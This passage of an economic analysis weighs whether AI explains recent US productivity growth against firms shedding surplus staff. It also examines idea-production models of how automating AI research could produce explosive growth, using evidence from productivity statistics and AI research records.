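| 2022 | 2.5 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| 2023 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| First three quarters of 2026 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The first two rows come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs, Fourth Quarter and Annual Averages 2025, Preliminary* (2026), and the others from the November release. The pandemic distorts the early years. In 2020 firms laid off mostly less-skilled workers, which raised the average skill of the workforce. The bureau's index of workforce skill rose by 2.8% that year and fell by 0.8% the next.

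Productivity growth, measured over four quarters, peaked at 3.5% in the spring of 2024 and had slowed to 2.1% by the third quarter of 2026. Americans used AI far more in 2026 than in 2024, so the timing does not suggest that AI is the main cause of the growth.

Revisions make the latest quarters especially hard to read.

| Quarter | Earlier estimates, % | Estimate in November 2026, % |
|---|---|---|
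| Third, 2025 | 4.9, then 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| First, 2026 | 0.8, then 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Second, 2026 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

Quartz (2026) reported that the first-quarter figure had been cut to 0.3%, which was worse than economists had expected. Five months later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) put it at more than four times that. The 1.4% for the second quarter comes from the BLS release *Productivity and Costs, Second Quarter 2026, Preliminary* (2026). On average, the first figure in each row differs from the latest by about 0.8 points. BLS was due to publish its first revision of the 3.6% on 8 December 2026, and a one-point change in either direction would not be unusual.

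Revisions also affect the longer record. In March 2026 BLS brought in a more complete count of payrolls, which lowered its estimate of hours worked from the spring of 2024 onwards. The output estimate did not change, so output per hour went up, and average productivity growth since 2019 rose from 2.0% to 2.2%.

### How much came from TFP

Each year the Bureau of Labor Statistics breaks growth in output per hour into its components, most recently in *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026).

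| Contribution to growth, percentage points | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TFP | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Capital deepening | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Labour quality | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Output per hour (rounded) | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth nearly halved in 2025, while AI agents became much more capable and firms bought many more of them. Over 2019–25, however, TFP grew by 1.0% a year, compared with 0.6% in 2007–19. That 0.4-point increase accounts for a little over half of the improvement in growth of output per hour. TFP growth is still well below its rate during the computer boom, when it added 1.8 points a year.

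The 2025 figure may also change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that total factor productivity in private business grew by 1.3% in 2024, then raised the estimate to 1.5% nine months later.

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, read the 2025 figures as showing that capital spending, including on AI, had replaced efficiency as the source of growth. The breakdown of growth gives only weak support for this. Capital deepening contributed less in 2025 than in 2024, and it overtook TFP only because TFP's contribution fell by more. The capital stock grew by 2.7% in both years, but capital per hour grew more slowly in 2025 because hours worked began to rise again.

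The gains in 2025 were also narrow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) found that TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries, led by wholesale trade, compared with 13 of 21 in 2024, according to a November 2026 notice from Targeted News Service. BLS's *Productivity News Releases* show similarly narrow gains in output per hour in 2025. It rose by 4.4% in wholesale trade and 2.9% in retail trade, but it rose in only 15 of 30 selected service industries and 39 of 80 manufacturing industries. Hours fell in both wholesale and retail trade. Neither is an obvious place for language models to have their first large effect, although both have used older kinds of automation for decades.

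### The case that AI is already raising productivity

Erik Brynjolfsson is the best-known economist to argue that AI's productivity gains have started to arrive. He made his "harvest phase" claim in the *Financial Times* in February 2026, using the J-curve to argue that firms are now benefiting from earlier investment that the statistics did not count.

The March payroll revision showed that American firms had produced the same output with fewer hours of work than statisticians had thought, as one would expect if software were taking over some of the work. *The Productivity Institute's Q1 2026 (2026)* also reports that growth strengthened across nonfarm business after an unstable start to 2025.

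The industry data offer some support too. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025), TFP added 0.3 percentage points a year more to private business output growth in 2019–24 than in 2007–19. Professional and technical services accounted for 0.2 points of that increase. This industry includes lawyers, accountants, consultants and many programmers, who were among the earliest heavy users of chatbots. But ChatGPT was available for only the last two of those five years, and the switch to remote work in 2020 affected the same people.

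Pay has lagged behind productivity, as some theories of automation predict. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation, about half as fast as output per hour. Workers received 53.0% of the value of nonfarm business output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. But a weak job market would also hold down pay, even if firms weren't using AI.

Output per hour grew by about 1.3% a year in 2013–19 and has grown by about 2.4% a year since 2022, an increase of 1.1 percentage points. National surveys of time savings imply that AI has added at most 0.5 points a year. Unless those surveys greatly understate AI's effect, more than half of the increase must come from something else.

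### The case for surplus workers

Philip Luck, who directs the economics programme at CSIS, thinks nearly all of the rise in output per hour came from firms shedding surplus staff. Many firms kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover sooner than it did. Output per hour rose when they later let the surplus go or stopped replacing people who left.

If one of a warehouse's ten workers has nothing to do and leaves, the other nine move as many pallets as before, and output per worker rises by 11%. The warehouse's accounts would look the same if all ten had been busy and new software had replaced one of them. National totals are ambiguous in the same way. Luck calculates that labour input growth has slowed by about 1.3 points a year compared with 2013–19, while output growth has barely changed. He attributes the whole rise in TFP growth to the slowdown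 in labour input, but that is correct only if the missing workers had been producing very little.

Luck compared industries and found that growth in hours later slowed most in those that had kept the most surplus staff through 2021. He then tried six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, one of them based on about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted which industries cut back on hours after 2022 or where productivity sped up. When he included both surplus staff and AI exposure in the same calculation, only surplus staff mattered.

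This is the best evidence so far about the cause of the pickup, but its reach is limited. The detailed industry data end in 2024, before agents were in wide use. Productivity also varies so much between industries that a moderate effect of AI would be hard to find. Suppose a researcher splits 60 industries into 30 heavy users of AI and 30 light users, and that changes in productivity growth typically differ by two points from one industry to another for unrelated reasons. The gap between the two groups would then carry a margin of error of about one point a year:

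2 × 2 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 1.0

If AI were adding half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in the heavy-use industries and nothing elsewhere, the comparison would probably miss it. Luck accepts that his result rules out only effects large enough to move whole industries by 2024. Statistical noise could also account for part of his positive finding. If BLS overestimated an industry's hours in 2021 and measured them correctly later, the industry would seem to have hoarded workers and then released them.

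Luck also cites a measure of TFP from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts for utilisation, meaning how hard firms work their existing staff and machines. A factory that runs its machines for an extra shift produces more without any improvement in technology, and the adjustment removes such gains. Over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, this measure rose by 0.07%, while output per hour rose by about 2.5%.

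The gap between those two numbers is surprisingly large. If capital deepening and labour quality together contributed about 1.3 points, as BLS estimated for 2025, then higher utilisation would need to have added another 1.1 points in a single year. That is possible, but BLS has since raised its estimate of productivity growth over the same four quarters to 2.8%, so the adjusted figure may rise when the San Francisco Fed recalculates it. The measure is also less independent of the first argument than Luck suggests. When a firm sheds idle workers, average effort per worker rises, which is an increase in utilisation, so both pieces of evidence may reflect the same event.

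Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board also think that most of the pickup predates generative AI, but they expect AI to have large and lasting effects. They think growth could rise further in the next several years as data centres open and workers learn to use the tools.

The answer matters for public finances. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office included an allowance for AI-driven productivity growth in its main forecast for the first time. By its rule of thumb, a lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth changes federal borrowing by about $300 billion over ten years. Luck estimates that borrowing would be $2.2 trillion higher if all the gains from slower hiring disappeared, which by the same rule means growth about 0.7 points lower. The office has misjudged productivity growth before, when it sharply raised its ten-year forecast about three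 years before the computer boom ended.

### Testing the claim on 2026

Luck also argues that output itself should speed up in a technology boom, as it did between 1995 and 2000, when American output grew by about 5% a year, compared with its usual 3%. After the recessions of 2001 and 2009, by contrast, productivity jumped because firms cut hours faster than output. He thinks the recent figures resemble those of 2009. He also rejects the comparison with the early years of the personal computer, because hours were rising between 1987 and 1995, whereas he says they are now falling.

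Luck's figures stop in the first quarter of 2026, and BLS has since published two more quarters and revised the earlier ones. Output grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the first quarter, 2.4% in the second and 3.7% in the third. These rates average 2.7%, the same as in 2025 and below the 3% that Luck treats as normal. Output growth in 2026 therefore does not meet the test, although the third quarter came closer.

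But 2026 also differs from 2009 because firms are not cutting hours. Hours were flat in 2024, grew by 0.4% in 2025 and have grown at about the same rate in 2026. The fall after 2022 was mainly in the growth of hours, not their level.

The 1990s are also a demanding standard, because the labour force was growing much faster then. With hours growing by 0.4% a year, matching that decade's 5% output growth would require productivity growth of about 4.6%, faster than anything in the computer boom. If output per hour grew at the boom's rate of about 3%, output would grow by about 3.4% today. Actual growth of 2.7% is 0.7 points below that, compared with 2.3 points below the 1990s rate.

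The surplus-worker explanation also predicts that productivity growth will return to its old pace once the surplus is gone. Four-quarter growth has slowed from 3.5% to 2.1% in a little over two years, as Luck would expect, but it is still above the 1.3% of 2013–19 and the 1.5% of 2007–19. If it stays above 2% through 2027, five years after the supposed adjustment began, surplus workers will be a poor explanation.

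Errors in counting hours could make productivity growth look faster or slower than it is. The Productivity Institute raises the possibility that the figures miss some unauthorised immigrants. If the number of uncounted workers grew in the early 2020s, the official figures understated growth in hours and overstated productivity growth. If many of those workers have since left, the figures understate recent productivity growth.

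### Building data centres and using them

Building data centres counts towards GDP, so AI can raise GDP before anyone uses it for work. Carollo and colleagues describe a sharp rise in investment in data centres and in the chips and other equipment inside them.

Much of that equipment comes from abroad, and imports do not count towards GDP. Suppose a company building a data centre spends $60 million on imported chips and servers and $40 million on American design, construction and electrical work. Investment rises by $100 million, statisticians subtract the $60 million of imports, and GDP rises by $40 million. If Americans did that work in 400,000 hours, they produced $100 an hour, which is close to the national average, so output per hour across the economy hardly changed. A construction boom can therefore make GDP growth look strong while doing almost nothing for productivity.

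Once the data centre opens, it raises output per hour because it sells computing with few employees. Suppose its owner has to earn $24 million a year from the equipment because chips lose value quickly. Growth accounting records that $24 million as capital deepening. Only customers' gains beyond what they pay for the service appear as total factor productivity (TFP), the part people usually mean when they say AI makes an economy more productive.

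The accounts also measure equipment's contribution by its cost. If half the data centre's capacity is idle in its first year, BLS still counts the full $24 million as a capital input, although the centre sells only $12 million of computing. The difference lowers measured TFP. A rapid build-up of data centres could therefore lower TFP growth for a while, which is one benign explanation for the weak figure in 2025.

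The official capital figures show little sign of the boom so far. Computers and other information-processing equipment added 0.3 points to the growth of the capital stock in 2024, less than in either of the two previous years. BLS has not yet published the equipment figure for 2025, but the total capital stock grew no faster that year than in the four years before. Rising prices may be part of the reason. Carollo and colleagues report that memory chips and other inputs have become more expensive, so some of the extra spending has gone to higher prices rather than more computing power.

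### Has Europe sped up too?

European firms can buy the same AI models as American ones, so a large effect in the United States should also appear in Europe, perhaps after some delay, but there is little sign of a shared boom. Baily, Kane and colleagues (2025) describe slow growth around the world, with productivity growing faster in the United States than in many comparable economies. They attribute the American lead partly to the country's public and private research. The revival of 1996–2004 was also largely American, so the United States could simply be adopting technology well again, as it has long done.

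The comparison also poses a problem for Luck's explanation. Many European governments paid employers to keep staff on during the pandemic, so European firms should have had at least as many surplus workers to release. If releasing them were enough to cause a lasting rise in productivity growth, Europe should have had one too.

An AI effect in Europe might also be too small to find. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that adoption raised a European firm's output per worker by about 4%. If adopters produced a quarter of Europe's output, its productivity would be about 1% higher, or roughly 0.3 points a year if the gain came over three years. Energy prices and the war in Ukraine could easily have hidden a gain of that size.

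### The wager between Gordon and Brynjolfsson

Gordon and Brynjolfsson registered their bet on the website Long Bets. According to the terms quoted by geekway, Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in private nonfarm business averages "over 1.8 percent per year" from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The stake is $400, though Brynjolfsson told Marketplace he sees it as a bet on their reputations. According to irvingwb (2021), a blog on technology and the economy, Gordon agreed that the pandemic would speed up the digitisation of work and raise productivity a little, but not by enough for him to lose the bet.

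Brynjolfsson is ahead. Counting from the end of 2019, output per hour had grown by 2.2% a year for six and three quarter years by the third quarter of 2026, which leaves three and a quarter. The growth rate g that would produce an average of exactly 1.8% over the ten years solves:

1.022^6.75 × (1 + g)^3.25 = 1.018^10

Output per hour has already risen about 15.8%, and it must rise more than about 19.5% in total for Brynjolfsson to win his bet with Gordon. That requires a further rise of more than about 3.2% from the current level, or about 1.0% a year. Gordon wins if growth is slower.

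| Growth from late 2026 to the end of 2029, % a year | Average for the decade, % a year | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | Gordon |
| 1.0 | 1.8 | Too close to call |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | Brynjolfsson |
| 2.2 | 2.2 | Brynjolfsson |

Brynjolfsson would win even if growth returned to the 1.5% of the previous business cycle. Gordon's best hopes are a downward revision and a recession. If BLS lowered the average so far from 2.2% to 2.0%, undoing the change it made in March, Brynjolfsson would need about 1.4% a year in the remaining years. If output per hour fell by 1.5% in one year, as it did in 2022, he would need about 2.1% a year in the other remaining years. geekway reports that Brynjolfsson is not yet claiming victory. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 forecasters gave him a 66% chance on the question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*.

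The bet has become a poor test of what the two economists disagree about. Brynjolfsson could now win with growth of 1.1% a year until 2030, which is slower than the average of either slow period since 1973 and about as slow as the 2010s. Gordon would then lose $400 even though he was right that growth would stay slow. He could also lose because of gains made before ChatGPT existed. Growth in 2027–29 alone would be better evidence about AI than the average for the decade.

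### Data still to come

In each of the past two years, BLS published its first estimate of annual TFP growth in March, so the 2026 figure should arrive in spring 2027. Another year near 0.8% would be hard to reconcile with a harvest phase, unless new data centres were partly idle. Growth well above 1.0%, with capital growing at its usual pace, would be the first sign in national data that people are getting more out of AI than it costs them.

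Hiring will provide a second test. If firms start to add workers again and productivity growth falls back below 1.5%, Luck's explanation will look right. If hours grow by 1% a year and output per hour still grows by more than 2%, output will be rising by over 3% a year, which surplus staff could not explain.

Industry figures could be the most informative once they cover 2025 and 2026 in detail. In one approach, Syverson (2026) multiplies each sector's productivity growth by its share of all hours worked to get its contribution to national growth, then compares that with the share of its firms that have adopted AI, as measured by a Census Bureau survey. A sector with 10% of hours and 3% growth contributes 0.3 percentage points. But a large sector can contribute a lot with only ordinary growth, which could be mistaken for an effect of AI. It would be better to compare AI adoption with the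 change in each sector's growth since 2022, and to measure adoption by how much firms spend on AI rather than by how many use it.

American statistics on AI use are still limited. Luck supports the AI DATA Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would have federal agencies collect more data on AI and report annually on its effects on the labour force. In June 2026, BLS published detailed TFP figures for manufacturing industries in 2023. At that pace, the 2026 figures will not come out until mid-2029, a few months before the bet ends.

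## Are new ideas getting harder to find, and can AI offset it?

Cheaper bookkeeping or faster programming raises output per hour once. Growth stays high only if better products and methods keep arriving, and most of those come from research. AI could greatly increase the number of researchers. But for decades rich countries have needed more and more researchers just to keep growth steady, and forecasts of explosive growth depend on AI adding researchers faster than that need grows.

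### The rising cost of progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth of any outcome into two parts:

growth of the outcome = effective number of researchers × research productivity

The number of effective researchers in a field is its research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so it also reflects money spent on equipment. If 100 researchers improve a battery by 10% a year, and twenty years later the same 10% takes 400 researchers, research productivity has fallen by three quarters.

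Computer chips followed this pattern. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or roughly 35% growth a year. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in the industry therefore fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). The headline goes too far, since chip density kept doubling, though each doubling took more research.

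American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, at a fairly steady rate. Over the 40 years to 2009, research on better corn and soybean seeds grew about 23-fold on the narrowest measure and several-fold on a broader one. Bloom and colleagues also compared the years of life saved by progress against cancer with the number of published clinical trials. Each trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but just over one year by 2006. The figure had risen in the decade before the mid-1980s.

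"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses growth in total factor productivity (TFP) as the outcome of research across the whole American economy, and estimates that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

### Objections to the measure

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises the most basic objection, questioning why constant exponential growth should be the benchmark. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip added about 2,000 in 1971 and adds tens of billions today, so chip research has become vastly more productive when measured in transistors per researcher. Percentages are still the right unit for forecasting economic growth, which is itself a percentage. But the finding is about how much research steady growth requires, and it does not mean that scientists have become worse at their jobs.

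The outcome measures are also imperfect. Chip researchers have worked on power use and reliability as well as density, and TFP reflects much that is unrelated to research. Errors like these could change the size of the decline but are unlikely to explain all of it, because the decline appears in fields that measure progress in very different ways.

People disagree more about the cause. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) reviews the dispute. One explanation, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge, is that scientists must study longer before they can add anything, because earlier scientists discovered so much. Others blame scientific institutions, which they think have become rigid and lack real competition between ideas. A third possibility is that the easy discoveries have run out.

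How much AI can help depends on why ideas are getting harder to find. If the cause is the burden of knowledge, meaning that researchers must learn more before they can contribute, AI would remove most of it, because a model has already absorbed much of the published literature and its developer can run as many copies as there are chips for. If the cause is rigid institutions, they might use cheap AI researchers to produce more papers of the kind they already reward. If the easy discoveries are gone, AI can still help, but mainly by adding more researchers.

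### The idea production function

Economists describe these forces with an idea production function. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the standard version, which goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995. Written as a growth rate, it is:

growth of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, such as chip density or TFP. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort, since twice as many researchers may make less than twice the progress. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the field advances.

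If λ is 1 and a technology doubles, a field with a β of 0.2 needs 15% more researchers (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15) to keep the technology growing at the same rate. A field with a β of 1 needs twice as many, and one with a β of 3.1 needs between eight and nine times as many.

β can be estimated by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips that is 6.8 / 35, or about 0.2. For the whole economy, research productivity falls by about 5.3% a year, and Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.1. Research productivity fell faster each year in chips than in the economy as a whole, but it fell much less for each doubling achieved. Chip research came to need 18 times the effort, while the technology became millions of times better.

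With a constant β, long-run TFP growth equals λ times the growth rate of research effort, divided by β. If λ is 1, β is 3.1 and research effort grows by 4% a year, TFP grows by about 1.3% a year. If effort grows by only 1% a year, because populations stop growing and most people who could become scientists already have the chance, TFP growth falls to 0.3%. On these numbers, we should expect slow growth unless something other than people can do research.

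AI changes L. If AI systems can do research as well as people, the number of AI researchers is the computing power available multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Better software then means more researchers, who write better software. When A stands for software and computing power stays fixed, the formula becomes:

growth of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if β is smaller than λ, and slows down if β is larger. Ord points out that this describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour and leaves out any rise in its intelligence, so it may understate what could happen.

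In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If λ is 1, these correspond to a β of about 0.5 to 0.8, low enough for software research to speed itself up. Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty is large.

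### When does growth become explosive?

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the idea to the whole economy. AI workers can produce goods, improve software, design chips or do other research. Each of these eventually lets the economy run more AI workers. Growth becomes explosive, in the sense that its rate keeps rising, if:

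fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI has taken over in production (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) or all other research (A). Each β measures diminishing returns in that kind of research, and 1−α is labour's share of income.

Each term shows how many more AI workers the economy ends up with, through one route, if it starts with 1% more of them. In production, the extra workers raise output by fY%, and the economy can spend the extra income on chips. In software research, they raise effort by fS%, which eventually makes software fS/βS% better. Hardware research works the same way. Other research raises TFP, which also leads firms to invest in more capital, and dividing by labour's share accounts for this investment.

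Davidson and colleagues' calibration is close to βS = 1, βH = 0.2, βA = 3.1 and a labour share of 0.6:

| Where AI does the tasks | Weight on the automated share | Share needed if AI works only there |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 | 100% |
| Software research | 1 / 1 = 1 | 100% |
| Hardware research | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 20% |
| Other research | 1 / (0.6 × 3.1) ≈ 0.54 | cannot reach 1 |

The weights add up to 7.54, so if AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, that share must exceed 1/7.54, or 13%, for each increase in AI workers to lead to a larger one. At 10%, an extra 1% of AI workers leads to a further 0.75%, then 0.57%, and so on, and the increases add up to about 4%. At 15%, each increase is larger than the one before.

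Growth would respond well before automation reaches the threshold. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for VoxEU, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues estimate that automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

AI has probably not reached 13% yet, because a task counts only when AI does it without a person, and the share covers all work, including nursing and plumbing. A lawyer who uses a chatbot to draft a contract faster has not automated the task in this sense.

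Fully automating software research alone gives a sum of exactly 1, the threshold for explosive growth. In the simulation that drew most attention, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5% of everything else. The sum is then 1 + 0.05 × 6.54, or about 1.33, and output in the model becomes infinite within six years. They regard this as showing what is possible, and the calculation leaves out bottlenecks.

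### How sensitive is the answer?

βS is estimated from a short history of AI research, and changing its value affects the two headline results very differently.

| βS | Sum with only software research automated | Sum with 5% of other tasks as well | Equal share needed everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 1.99 | 12% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 13% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 14% |
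| 3 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 15% |

The 13% figure barely changes. The six-year explosion no longer occurs once βS reaches 1.5, although AI could restore it by taking over more work elsewhere. With βS at 3, AI would need to do about 10% of other tasks, instead of 5%, for the explosion to occur.

The 13% threshold depends on hardware, because chip research has such a low β that it contributes two thirds of the sum at that point. If βH were 1 instead of 0.2, the threshold would rise to 28%. The 0.2 figure may not apply, because it describes past gains in chip density, and better designs lead to more AI workers only after someone has built factories to make the chips. Chip makers might also be close to physical limits that don't appear in the record since 1971.

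For software, the main doubt is about computing power, which researchers need to run experiments. Laboratories increased their staff and their chips together, so if some past progress came from the chips, adding millions of AI researchers without more chips would achieve less than the estimates imply. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got opposite answers from two specifications. Extra research labour can replace computing power if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, but not if experiments must grow along with the largest models. In Chan and colleagues' reading, the second case would rule out an explosion driven by software alone. Nobody outside the companies knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

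### Bottlenecks in research

The condition also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so that plenty of one can make up for a lack of another. Jones and Tonetti's weak links apply to research as much as to production. If tasks are harder to substitute, the f in each term becomes AI's weight in the result instead of the share of tasks that AI does, and that weight shrinks as AI labour becomes abundant.

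Suppose AI does 20% of the tasks in hardware research, which is enough by itself for explosive growth in the table above, but the elasticity is 0.5. If the number of AI workers rises tenfold and AI takes over no new tasks, AI's weight falls from 20% to 2.4%, and the hardware term falls from 1 to 0.12. To keep its weight at 20%, AI would have to do about 44% of the tasks after a tenfold rise in AI workers and 71% after a hundredfold rise, with people concentrating on the rest.

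Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter but show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The same is true in Jones and Tonetti's model, so the two teams agree on most of the mathematics and differ mainly over how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues do not estimate that speed from data, and the 13% figure does not depend on it, so the figure is a poor guide to how close the economy is to explosive growth.

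Ord raises a separate problem with infinite output. The equations assume that improvements feed back instantly, but a real laboratory has to train a new model before the model can help. Suppose AI doubles its speed in two years, then again in one year, then in six months, and so on. It would become infinitely fast after four years. If training kept each doubling from taking less than three months, AI would eventually become 16 times faster every year, but never infinitely fast. Ord shows that a true singularity requires the time for each round to shrink rapidly towards zero, which seems very unlikely. Growth could still speed up enormously before that limit mattered.

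### What AI has discovered so far

If AI is already speeding up discovery, records should show more discoveries, especially where answers are easy to check. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collects such records and tests whether the pace changed around January 2026.

| Record | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 in 2025 | 39 by early August |
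| Security flaws in cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 in 2025 | 36 by late June |
| Security flaws that Microsoft disclosed | 1,243 in 2025 | 1,927 by mid-August |
| New combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | about 50 points a year | no change of pace |

The sharp rise in reported security flaws exaggerates the gain in useful knowledge. People credited much of the rise in OpenSSL and cURL to AI, but 12 of the 15 cURL flaws linked to AI were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across all software, the number of reported flaws grew by 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers are known to have used grew by 10%, although attacks often come months after a flaw becomes public.

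Papers are an even weaker measure. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) analysed arXiv in June and found that papers contained no more figures, tables or theorems than before and that mathematicians made errors in theorems about as often. Output per author had risen since late 2022, but mostly because papers had more co-authors.

METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but only modestly. Results from the autumn have since made that judgment out of date. METR had cited the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size, as an example of a field without acceleration. Six improvements since 2010 had lowered the best known value by only 0.0024, to 2.3713. In October OpenAI published a method that lowered it to 2.25, about 50 times as much progress as the six combined,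 and in November it proved that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Earlier in the year, METR reports, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, one of 18 problems that Stephen Smale set in 1998 for the new century.

These results are strong evidence that AI can find ideas that had become extremely hard for people to find, but weaker evidence about research productivity, which also depends on cost. Companies choose which successes to announce, and outsiders rarely learn how much computing went into the failures. Even a famous theorem doesn't raise TFP until someone uses it to make something.

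METR also examined seven records of optimisation, including the time needed to train a small language model, the speed of commercial planning software and the strength of the chess engine Stockfish. None showed a change comparable to those in security or mathematics. METR called this a puzzle because optimisation should suit AI well.

### AI research on AI

The feedback loop needs gains in software research, and companies do most of that work in private. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of its research and development that AI completes by itself, with people giving only general direction, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If the August share is used as fS and βS is set at 1, Anthropic would be about a quarter of the way to the threshold through software alone. That estimate is generous, because the easiest work is usually automated first and a share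 of work is not the same as a share of its value.

Researchers also report large speedups. METR (2026) lists self-reported gains of around four times from Anthropic's documentation of its Mythos Preview model and around two times from METR's own survey, and both sources advise great caution. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that each researcher is plausibly more than twice as productive, since Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. His estimate should be discounted because on GitHub far more code led to few extra releases. Tests of the models themselves are becoming less helpful, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

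The most direct evidence is pretraining loss. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's loss over time, measured on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham at METR, fitted two straight lines to this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Past relationships between model size and loss would have suggested that the decline would slow.

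AI research assistants are only one possible explanation for the change. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that solving the problem in early 2026 let it apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use a backlog of computing power. This explanation fits the timing about as well as AI assistance does, and gw is right that other explanations should be judged against it.

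Progress in AI may also depend on better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. If the same holds for the largest models, AI that discovers better designs would speed up the smaller part of progress, unless it also improves the data. The models in the study were far smaller than commercial ones, and the period it covers ends before the recent acceleration.

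Finished models have also improved faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If AI agents were driving progress, one might expect a company that had already sped up to do so again. A single doubling at each company looks more like the two adopting reasoning training at different times. Anthropic's pretraining loss could help separate these explanations because it doesn't reflect reasoning training, which comes later. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

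AI probably speeds up AI research, since AI researchers use it for much of their daily work, but the evidence does not yet show by how much. METR (2026) identifies the effect of better models on the pace of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the feedback loop.

### Fields where answers are slow to check

Mathematicians can check a proof by computer and programmers can run a program, but a biologist may have to grow cells for weeks to test a hypothesis, and a drug company has to give the drug to patients and wait. Chan and colleagues note that AI models have learned mathematics and programming partly by making many attempts and quickly finding out which ones worked. Feedback in biology is slower, noisier and more expensive, so AI may learn more slowly there and have fewer chances to use what it learns.

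Measured gains from AI in laboratory science are scarce. The best-known claim, in a 2024 paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was that AI had helped a company's scientists discover 44% more new materials. In 2025 the university said it had no confidence in the paper's data. AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes are an advance, but the number of correct predictions does not measure how much sooner a treatment will reach patients.

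Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight to test. If AI made design instant, the drug would still take eight years. AI could help more by choosing better candidates. If it raised the share of drugs that survive testing from one in ten to one in five, companies would need to test half as many drugs for each one approved, though each test would take as long as before.

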